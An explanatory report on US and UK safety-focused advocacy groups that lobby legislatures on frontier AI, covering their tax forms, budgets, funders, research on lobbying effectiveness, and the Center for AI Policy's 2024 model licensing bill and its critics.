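# Safety-Focused Advocacy Organizations Lobbying Legislatures on Frontier AI

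## What these organizations are and the rules they lobby under

Safety-focused AI advocacy organizations are nonprofits that press lawmakers to reduce the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known in the United States are Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. Similar groups lobby in London and Brussels. Safety-focused organizations draft bills, meet legislators and their staff, collect endorsements and oppose bills they think are dangerous, and some spend money on elections.

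Legislators usually define the key terms with numbers. US state bills often count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It compares nine sets of rules, with analysis through June 2026.

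The groups in this report differ from others that work on the same bills because law against catastrophic risk is their main aim, or close to it. A research institute mainly produces analysis and may never ask a legislator for a vote. A trade association lobbies just as hard as any advocacy group, but for the companies that pay its dues. A general consumer group may endorse a frontier AI bill in a year when it works mostly on privacy or product safety. The distinction is blurry in practice, since Americans for Responsible Innovation also works on harms that AI causes today, and Encode takes on a wider set of risks than most.

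### Why the field formed in 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year governments were treating AI safety as urgent. Britain hosted a summit on it, EU negotiators reworked their draft AI Act to cover generative models, and OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, as CSIS recounts. Congress was also alarmed, but no advocacy group had a bill ready, and few of the many ideas researchers had were in a form that a congressional office could introduce.

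Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, later called such ideas "orphaned policies" in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays, meaning good proposals that nobody had worked out in detail and nobody in politics was championing. He estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate. The ratio is rough, since the count is his own and he was raising money for an advocacy group at the time. Still, the founding dates are consistent with people noticing a gap in 2023 and moving quickly to fill it.

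| Group | Founded | Legal form | Legislature targeted | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 (closed 2025) | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Licensing of the most capable models |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Federal safeguards against both present and catastrophic harms; no moratorium on state laws |
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | Congress and state legislatures | State safety laws; no moratorium |
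| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | California, then mainly Congress | Security and tracking of advanced chips |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying since 2024 | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Preparation for loss of control and other national security risks |
| Secure AI Project | Active by 2025 | Nonprofit | State legislatures | Safety frameworks and incident reporting |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3) with a (c)(4) arm | Congress and EU institutions | Binding safety rules; no superintelligence until it is safe |
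| ControlAI | 2023 | UK nonprofit company | UK Parliament, later also Congress | A ban on superintelligence |

### What the bills ask for, from light to heavy

Frontier AI bills use a few policy tools, which are easiest to rank by how much control each takes from the developer.

The most basic requirement is a safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. The developer usually has to publish the plan, though it may black out trade secrets. It still chooses its own tests and limits. CSIS found a safety framework requirement in all nine texts it compared, one of which was a proposal by the AI company Anthropic.

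Incident reporting goes further, because a government body learns of serious failures that a company might have kept to itself. Deadlines in the state bills range from 24 hours, when lives are in imminent danger, to 15 days. Whistleblower protection bars developers from punishing employees who report dangers or violations. It places little burden on companies, and most of the nine texts include it, although New York's legislators dropped it from their law.

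Jurisdictions disagree on whether to require third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. Lawmakers in California and New York included an audit requirement in their bills but removed it from the final versions, while Illinois kept one. European negotiators also fought over audits, and their code of practice for general-purpose models requires outside evaluation but lets companies skip it in some cases, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

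Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes. No official has to approve anything in advance, but a court may decide years later that the company's precautions fell short, and the damages could be enormous. Whether this is a heavier burden than an audit is debatable, and depends on how likely the company thinks the harm is. Licensing is the heaviest of these rules because the developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a covered model, and the government can refuse.

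So far legislatures have mostly passed the less demanding rules. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, including a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while modest bills that resemble existing industry practice became law. A group that wins a safety framework law may therefore have secured something the largest developers were already doing voluntarily, which is a smaller achievement than getting them to do something they did not want to do. Such a law may still be worth having, since a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it likes.

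### Legal forms

US tax law affects how these groups organize because it links how much a group may lobby to how donations to it are taxed. Section 501(c) of the tax code lists the kinds of organization that pay no federal income tax.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes two ways of measuring those limits. By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, a standard with no fixed number. Most charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a spending formula instead, though fewer than 2% of those eligible have done so.

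Under the formula, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. A charity with a budget of $5 million could therefore spend $400,000. The ceiling is $1 million a year, which a charity reaches at a budget of $17 million, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it persistently overspends. State and federal lobbying both count toward the limit, so a charity that spends heavily in Sacramento can spend less in Washington.

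Much useful work falls outside the lobbying limits. *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* (Maskell, 2008) lists nonpartisan research and technical advice requested by a government body among the exceptions. The research may take a position on a bill, provided it does not urge readers to act. A research institute can therefore do much to shape a bill without lobbying in the legal sense.

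A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby much more freely. The IRS allows it to make lobbying its primary activity and to do some campaign work, as long as campaigning is not primary. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot or will not give to one. It also becomes ineligible for federal grants and loans if it lobbies federal officials directly. Trade associations, which are 501(c)(6) organizations, have much the same freedom to lobby, so the legal difference between a safety group and an industry lobby is slight.

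Many organizations want both tax-deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby, and a charity can get both by setting up a (c)(4) affiliate. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in 1983 when it upheld the limits on lobbying by charities. According to Maskell, the affiliate must be separately incorporated, keep its own books, and not fund itself from the charity's deductible donations. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has such an affiliate, its Action Fund.

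A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited contributions from people, companies and unions, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money. It may also spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A super PAC must publicly name its donors, while a (c)(4) generally need not, so people can avoid disclosure by giving through a (c)(4), which is then the named donor. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of a super PAC's money can stay hidden.

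### Direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying and what the filings leave out

Asking a senator's aide to support a bill is direct lobbying, while asking the public to phone the senator about it is grassroots lobbying. The tax rules cap a charity's grassroots spending at a quarter of its overall lobbying limit, so the $5 million charity above could spend at most $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. An advertisement that praises a bill usually counts as grassroots lobbying only if it includes a call to action, such as the senator's phone number.

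The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers direct contact with federal officials and the work that supports it, but not campaigns aimed only at the public. In stricter states such as New York and California, spending more than $5,000 on such campaigns can trigger reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*.

An organization with its own lobbyists must register with Congress once its federal lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. A person counts as a client's lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. These thresholds are in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House.

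Registered groups report every quarter on the issues and bills they worked on, the lobbyists involved, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the money they spent, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A report can show that a group lobbied the Senate on a particular bill, but it need not include which senators' offices the group visited or whether it supported or opposed the bill. People below the 20% threshold are not named, but the cost of their lobbying time still counts toward the total.

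Lobbying totals are hard to compare between organizations because two groups with identical operations could file quite different numbers, depending on the method they use. Under the standard method, a group leaves out most state lobbying and the fees it pays to run advertisements urging people to contact their representatives. Charities and trade associations may use tax-code definitions instead, but they must then include state and grassroots lobbying, according to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House.

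The information in the filings is mostly sound. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimates from a sample of 101 quarterly reports that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of all such reports. But the law does not require the auditors to look for organizations that never registered, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying done. Reported spending is best read as a rough record of direct federal lobbying, and it is a poor guide to a group such as the Secure AI Project that works mainly in the states.

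### The path of a bill

In California, a bill starts when a person or group persuades a legislator to take on an idea, according to the California State Assembly. That legislator becomes the bill's author, and the outside organization that helped write it and organizes support is its sponsor. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the member who introduces the bill.) State attorneys in the Office of Legislative Counsel write the formal text even when a group supplies its own draft, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, and the group can then check whether its provisions are still there.

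The bill next goes to a policy committee, normally no sooner than 30 days after introduction. Groups use that time to send letters, recruit allies and meet with members, and they can testify at the hearing. If the bill would cost the state money, an appropriations committee also takes it up, and the debate shifts to its effect on the budget. Most bills then need 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, and the process repeats in the other chamber. Legislators can amend the bill at any stage, so a sponsor has to keep watching the text. The governor then has 12 days to act, or longer for bills that arrive at the end of a session, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes after both chambers have passed a bill, so lobbyists on every side have another chance to influence it.

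Outside sponsorship of bills is common in California. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40% of bills introduced from 1993 to 2014 had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when Kroeger matched them with unsponsored bills on several other characteristics. This is decent evidence that sponsors help bills pass, but it cannot rule out that groups pick bills that already have good prospects.

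Congress has the same basic stages of introduction, committee, floor vote and presidential action, but a much less fixed timetable. Party leaders decide what reaches the floor, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) warns that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence. A group can still offer draft text to a member's staff, find a sponsor and cosponsors, suggest edits before a committee votes, and urge the president to sign or veto. But it often has a better chance of getting a few paragraphs into a bill that Congress is going to pass anyway, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Opponents of state AI laws have tried to use the NDAA to override those laws.

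## Budgets, staff and the evidence on what lobbying achieves

The US groups that lobby on frontier AI are small. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $2.6 million in 2024 and had eight employees, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $2.4 million and had four. Both had only just started, and in 2023 ARI spent about $23,000 and the Action Fund $139,000. These figures come from Form 990, the yearly return that tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS, as reported by Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings.

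| Organization | Revenue, 2024 | Spending, 2024 | Employees | Fees to outside lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $5.24 million | $2.59 million | 8 | $467,500 |
| ARI's sister charity | $4.63 million | $0.95 million | not given | not given |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $3.58 million | $2.39 million | 4 | $501,237 |

ARI had less money available than its revenue suggests. At the end of 2024, donors still owed it $3.1 million in pledges, which it had already booked as income, and its unrestricted reserves were $30,427, or about four days of spending. The Action Fund had more cash but hardly any staff. In the year it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's first frontier AI safety bill, it spent nearly three-quarters of its money on outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors.

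Figures for the other groups are harder to find. The Center for AI Policy had about ten staff before it ran out of money in 2025. Encode's outside lobbying firm, HillNorth, reported no spending in its latest federal filing, according to congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. This is weak evidence that Encode is inactive, because firms don't have to state a figure when a client pays them less than $5,000 in a quarter, and much of Encode's work is at the state level.

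### Why disclosed lobbying is smaller than the budget

According to its 2024 return, ARI spent about 53% of its money on advocacy and lobbying, 21% on policy research, 7% on communications and coalitions, and the remaining fifth on management and fundraising. Only the first category is mostly lobbying in the legal sense, and even that includes building relationships with officials, some of which a group may not have to report. Federal lobbying reports usually leave out state lobbying as well.

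Legis1, which sells data on Congress, puts ARI's disclosed federal lobbying at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, or about $1.4 million a year. This may be too high. ARI files its own reports, as a July 2026 entry in the U.S. Senate database shows, and a group's own report is supposed to include what it pays outside firms. If Legis1 added the firms' reports to ARI's, it counted the same money twice. But Legis1 lists only $140,000 for Navigators Global over the whole period, while ARI's tax return shows payments of $240,000 to that firm in 2024 alone. Some of the fee may have been for work that federal law does not count as lobbying, or Legis1's data may be incomplete.

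Comparisons made for fundraising deserve even more caution. A 2026 appeal to donors put the biggest safety (c)(4)'s 2025 lobbying spending at $310,000, a figure that is hard to reconcile with ARI's filings even if Legis1 double-counted.

### What the AI companies spend

In 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Meta spent more on lobbying in that quarter than ARI and the Action Fund together spent on everything in 2024. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

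The companies that build only AI started from much less. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the second quarter, Issue One reported $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Anthropic now spends more on federal lobbying in one quarter than ARI has disclosed in an average year.

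Headcounts show much the same pattern. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers and self-driving vehicles. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on these subjects in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up from 1,332 in 2022. They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since many lobbyists have several clients. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. The other 18% included unions and universities, so the safety groups' share must be much smaller.

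The gap is real, but these numbers probably exaggerate it. Meta's total covers every issue it lobbies on, including some unrelated to frontier AI. Tanglis and O'Grady count a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Software companies supplied less than a third of the corporate lobbyists they found. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a figure that probably has the same problem. The companies also have different goals, since Anthropic supports some of the rules that its rivals lobby against.

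### Estimates for the whole field

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe estimated that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He counted staff on the websites and LinkedIn pages of US organizations that favor some kind of AI governance, sorted them by job title, and split managers' time between research and advocacy. This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6. The ratio drops to just under three if researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates.

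He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check his count, and the result depends a lot on whom he left out. Adding his own group's ten staff as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. But he also left out Epoch AI, a research group with 22 staff, and several large British institutes whose work reaches US policymakers, and including them would raise the ratio again. Researchers very likely outnumbered advocates by a wide margin. That does not necessarily mean there were too few advocates, since one good advocate can use the work of several researchers.

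The estimate for money is much weaker. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy looked through public grant lists in 2025 and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. Many advocacy grants are private, so the author raised the share to a best guess of 2.5%, with 90% confidence that it lay between 1% and 15%. The author then applied the 2.5% to a guess of $800 million a year for all AI safety spending, which gives $20 million for advocacy. The full range for the share gives $8 million to $120 million, and the $800 million was itself the middle of a range from $400 million to $2 billion.

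Grant records point to a much smaller total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts 2024 grants at $111.2 million, excluding companies' spending on their own safety research. ARI and the Action Fund together took in $8.8 million that year, which would be about 8% of that sum. So $20 million for the whole field is believable, but "under 3%" depends heavily on what counts as AI safety funding. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 77 organizations for the research group Rethink Priorities, also concluded that policy advocacy was neglected. All three authors come from the same small community, and two had worked for a group that was short of money.

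Since then, the Center for AI Policy has closed, and ARI hired another lobbying firm in January 2026. The biggest change is in political money. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI safeguards. That is twice the 2025 estimate for a year of advocacy by the whole field. AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic, have together put over $180 million into super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Any claim that advocacy gets 3% of safety money is therefore out of date, at least if election spending counts as advocacy.

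### Who pays, and who cannot

Three institutional funders recur. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advises wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended $3 million for ARI in August 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, has backed the Center for AI Policy, Encode and the Action Fund. The Future of Life Institute received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The institute runs its own (c)(4) and rarely funds others, but it has funded Encode.

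ARI may depend on one of these funders more than its early tax returns suggest. The nonprofit database Impala lists $16.8 million in support for ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The figure comes from a machine-written summary that gives no dates, so it needs verification. If it is right, at least $11 million must have arrived after 2024, because ARI's total revenue up to then was under $6 million.

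Most other foundations avoid funding (c)(4) groups. US law taxes a private foundation on money it earmarks for lobbying. A foundation may still give to a (c)(4) for charitable work, but it has to vet the group beforehand, restrict the grant in writing and collect reports on how the group spent it. Most would rather fund a charity than do this paperwork. Donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already deducted from their taxes, often refuse to make grants to (c)(4) groups, and so do many corporate matching programs.

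Individuals can give freely to a (c)(4), but doing so costs them more than giving to a charity. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 gets no deduction for the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000. The other $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. The same gift to a (c)(4) costs the full $1 million. This difference pushes money toward research even when a donor has no preference for it.

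Open Philanthropy explained its preference in late 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It worried about "sign uncertainty", meaning it could not tell whether a given policy would help or hurt. One of its examples was tighter regulation, which might push AI development to countries with lower safety standards. To see why this matters, suppose two $1 million grants each have a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If the first otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If the second also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is only 20. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants up to then had gone to universities, think tanks and individual researchers.

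This was a reasonable position in 2020, when there were few bills to support or oppose. It is harder to defend now that legislatures vote on frontier AI every year, because they will act whether or not anyone has resolved the uncertainty.

### Do donors with AI ties shape the agenda?

Critics within the AI safety community suspect that funders go easy on AI companies because of personal and financial ties. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Most of these critics blame trust rather than greed. They argue that people who know and trust a company's leaders will tend to favor grantees who want to work with companies over grantees who want to constrain them. In their view, the funder doesn't need to give grantees instructions, because its choice of grantees already determines which groups can afford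 to operate.

Green-Lowe offered a more ordinary explanation, that researchers fund researchers because that is the work they understand. He looked up the backgrounds of staff at five large AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic researchers and five political advocates. He had a stake in the question, since Open Philanthropy had turned his group down.

An Open Philanthropy official responded to such complaints in late 2024, writing that the reasons for a rejection cannot be inferred from the rejection itself, that several grantees regularly criticize the leading AI companies, and that some push for policies nearly all those companies oppose. The official conceded that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but said other donors had money available for it.

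Tallinn's grants also weaken the suspicion about company ties. He too was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his fund backed the Center for AI Policy, which wanted licensing, and PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. An investment in Anthropic therefore does not necessarily stop a donor from funding advocacy for policies that Anthropic might oppose. The worry about dependence on one or two funders is stronger because it does not require anyone to be biased. If one funder supplies most of a group's income, that funder's honest judgment about which policies are realistic will still matter a great deal.

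Opponents of regulation make nearly the opposite accusation, that safety advocacy serves Anthropic by burdening its competitors. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle. Rules that match what a company already does would cost it less than they cost its rivals. But the laws passed so far mostly exempt small developers, and the main rivals they cover, such as Google and OpenAI, can easily afford to write a safety framework. The accusation would be more convincing if applied to licensing, which could keep newcomers out altogether.

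### What lobbying can buy

Being outspent matters less than one might think. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which groups lobbied in Washington around 2000. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. This is partly because most issues had well-funded groups on both sides, and partly because existing policy is very hard to change, whoever is lobbying. That difficulty hinders safety groups when they ask Congress for a new law, but helps them when they defend state laws against a federal ban.

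Lobbying can be worth paying for even when its effect is small. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying barely changed a provision's chance of passing, but the average return was over 130% because so much was at stake. A donor who thinks AI could kill millions of people can likewise justify funding lobbying that only slightly changes a bill's chances. However, too few frontier AI bills have come to a vote for anyone to detect an effect that small.

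Field experiments give the cleanest evidence, because researchers choose at random which legislators are lobbied. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole had constituents contact randomly selected Michigan legislators about a bill, which raised the probability of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no detectable effect on legislators' support. The setting may matter, since Grose and colleagues found in *Social Lobbying* (2022) that state legislators were more likely to back a group's policy after a lobbyist met them socially than after a meeting in the office.

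Money can also affect who gets a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. This suggests why a group with no election money might struggle to get past junior staff, though it doesn't prove that the meetings changed any votes.

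The experiments test whether lobbying wins over individual legislators on a bill that already exists. They probably miss the most useful work of a small safety group, which often writes the bill, finds a legislator to introduce it and supplies the arguments. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them to get more done. Green-Lowe guesses that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and an aide that busy may welcome a finished draft. Eight people can do this work for a few offices, but not for all 535 in Congress.

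### How to tell whether a group made a difference

The most direct test of a lobbying group's influence is whether the text of a bill changed at its request. The best evidence is a dated letter or draft asking for particular wording, followed by an amendment that contains it. Even then, the bill's author may have planned the change anyway, or someone more powerful may have asked for the same thing. The evidence is much stronger if only the safety group wanted the change and a company opposed it than if everyone found it acceptable.

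A named sponsor role is easier to verify, because California's legislative records list a bill's sponsors. A listing proves that the group took part and that the bill's author was willing to say so publicly, but not that the bill would have failed without the group. A sponsor can also do its work well and still lose, as the Action Fund did when the governor vetoed SB 1047.

The remaining test is to compare sponsored bills with similar bills that had no sponsor. Kroeger did this for California bills on all subjects. There are too few frontier AI bills for that kind of statistical analysis, but it is still useful to compare them with similar bills in states where no safety group was active. The comparison should account for which party controlled the legislature, whether the big developers were opposed, and how much the bill demanded, since a group can raise its success rate by asking for less.

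Claims to have blocked a bill need a stricter standard. Most bills fail without anyone having to block them, so a bill's failure is very little evidence that a group opposing it made a difference. The evidence is stronger if the bill had the votes to pass or was attached to legislation that Congress was sure to pass, and if the legislators who turned against it gave reasons that the group had supplied.

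## The Center for AI Policy and its model licensing bill

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wrote a complete federal bill for licensing frontier AI. No member of Congress had asked for the bill, and none introduced it. The organization closed in 2025.

### Why write a bill nobody asked for

The group's director, Green-Lowe, explained the strategy in a May 2025 funding appeal. He thought safety advocates had wasted their chance in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but they had no bill ready, and that another chance might come after an AI-driven disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks and the Dodd-Frank banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, and both would have seemed implausible shortly before. Anyone who starts drafting after the disaster will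 probably be too late, so he wanted staffers to know the bill well in advance. He did not count on it passing in any particular year.

He chose Congress because its laws last longer than executive orders, which a new president can cancel, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress can also override state laws.

When the group raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, meetings tended to end quickly, but staffers who heard about mandatory audits invited the group back. The group therefore wrote the bill to require about as much as he thought staffers would listen to. He saw little point in concentrating on smaller requests, such as bills to fund voluntary safety standards, because these already had broad support, other groups were working on them, and he expected Congress to pass them once it got around to AI. This argument is weaker than his argument about timing,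 because those bills had not passed when he wrote and another advocate might have been useful.

Drafting a full bill also requires settling questions that a summary can skip. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI regulation in September 2023 and had not turned it into a bill by May 2025. Offices that found the whole bill too ambitious could use part of it, and the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) said they did not have to credit the group. It also offered three "bite-sized" proposals for offices that wanted something easier to support.

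The main argument against the strategy is that a bill without a sponsor makes its lack of support obvious and gives opponents extreme text to quote. Some sympathetic observers worried at the time that the strategy would narrow the range of policies Congress would consider. Technical details written years early can also go out of date, although the group tried to address this by letting regulators update the thresholds.

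### What the 2024 bill would have required

The Center for AI Policy posted the bill in March 2024 and formally released it on April 9 (Center for AI Policy, 2024). The center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years.

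The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section. It sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10²⁴ operations or more that met no higher test | Register the training plan and test monthly |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
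| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The 10²⁴ threshold was a hundredth of the figure that state bills often use. Thezvi, who supported most of the bill's core ideas, thought the threshold should have been higher.

Under the bill, a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and deployment. Each permit would cover one specific thing, so a company that added hardware or substantially changed its user base would have to apply again. Narrow tools such as fraud detectors and weather models could use a form shorter than two pages.

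The agency would score applications against a list of criteria. An applicant for a training permit would have to predict how the model's capabilities would develop, plan to halt if the predictions proved wrong, and guard against the model escaping. An applicant for a deployment permit would need a plan for shutting the model down and evidence that it was "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it would reliably do what people intended. The agency could also demand insurance or outside audits. But the bill set no passing score and let the agency consider an applicant's reputation, so a company could not know in advance what would be enough. Thezvi worried that officials would favor insiders.

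The bill would have monitored hardware through a registry of high-performance AI chips. Anyone who bought, sold or transported a single covered chip without filing the right form would have committed a crime, according to *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason.

The bill's liability rules were very tough. Liability was strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, though there was an exception for honest errors. It was also joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Both the government and private parties could sue. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable.

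The bill also set criminal penalties. A developer who trained a model after the agency refused a permit faced 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of about a year. As thezvi noticed, this created a bad incentive, since a company that expected a refusal might do better not to apply.

In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to chips or halt frontier AI work. The emergency could last up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it.

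The most aggressive clauses limited how far Congress and the courts could check the agency. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could reissue it after changing one important threshold or penalty by 20%, such as by raising a $1 million fine to $1.2 million. Even thezvi wanted this clause removed. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a court could reverse the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the reversal would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

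### One imagined model under the 2024 bill

Suppose a company in 2025 had planned a general-purpose model that needed 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well short of the frontier. The model would have started in the medium tier. Before training, the company would have registered the model's purpose, the training location and the maximum computing power it would use. It would then have tested the model every month.

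In the third month, the model scores 82% on one of the listed benchmarks. The limit is 80%, so the company has to report the score and stop training. The model is now high-concern, and the company needs permits for its hardware, the training run and the weights. Three randomly selected human officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", review each application with help from private technical experts and have 60 days to decide. They approve all three applications on condition that the company buys insurance and hires an outside auditor.

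When training ends, the company applies to deploy the model. A new panel takes another 60 days and refuses because the plan for shutting the model down is too weak. The company can take the case to an appeals board, which may review it from scratch, and then to court. If it wins and later changes the model substantially, it has to apply again.

Even without a refusal, the company could wait four months, or eight if it had to apply for the four permits one at a time. The bill also covered the case where the agency was too busy to meet its deadline. A delay that long is a minor drawback if the model could help someone build a weapon but a major one if it could not, so the value of the process depends heavily on whether the benchmarks can separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

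A company that wanted to publish the model's weights would have had a much harder time. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't trace its users, prevent modifications or shut it down. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions, but by thezvi's count, an open-weight model would still have failed five of the eight original deployment criteria.

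### The critics and the group's reply

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who wrote the Reason article, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had ever read. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that the government would block speech before publication. That objection is serious, but it probably does not rule out licensing in general. The First Amendment may protect some model code and outputs, but the government could still regulate them.

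Green-Lowe disputed three of Chilson's points in a letter to the editor. On the first, whether the bill regulated harmless systems such as weather models, Green-Lowe wrote that it explicitly exempted them. thezvi read the bill as allowing such systems to use the short form, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Under either reading, Chilson's description of an agency governing everything "from weather forecasting to weapons" was misleading.

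Chilson made the stronger argument about open-source software. He wrote that projects would have to verify and track all their users. The reply was that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point contradicts his claim about tracking, and a fee waiver is little help to a project that cannot meet the permit criteria.

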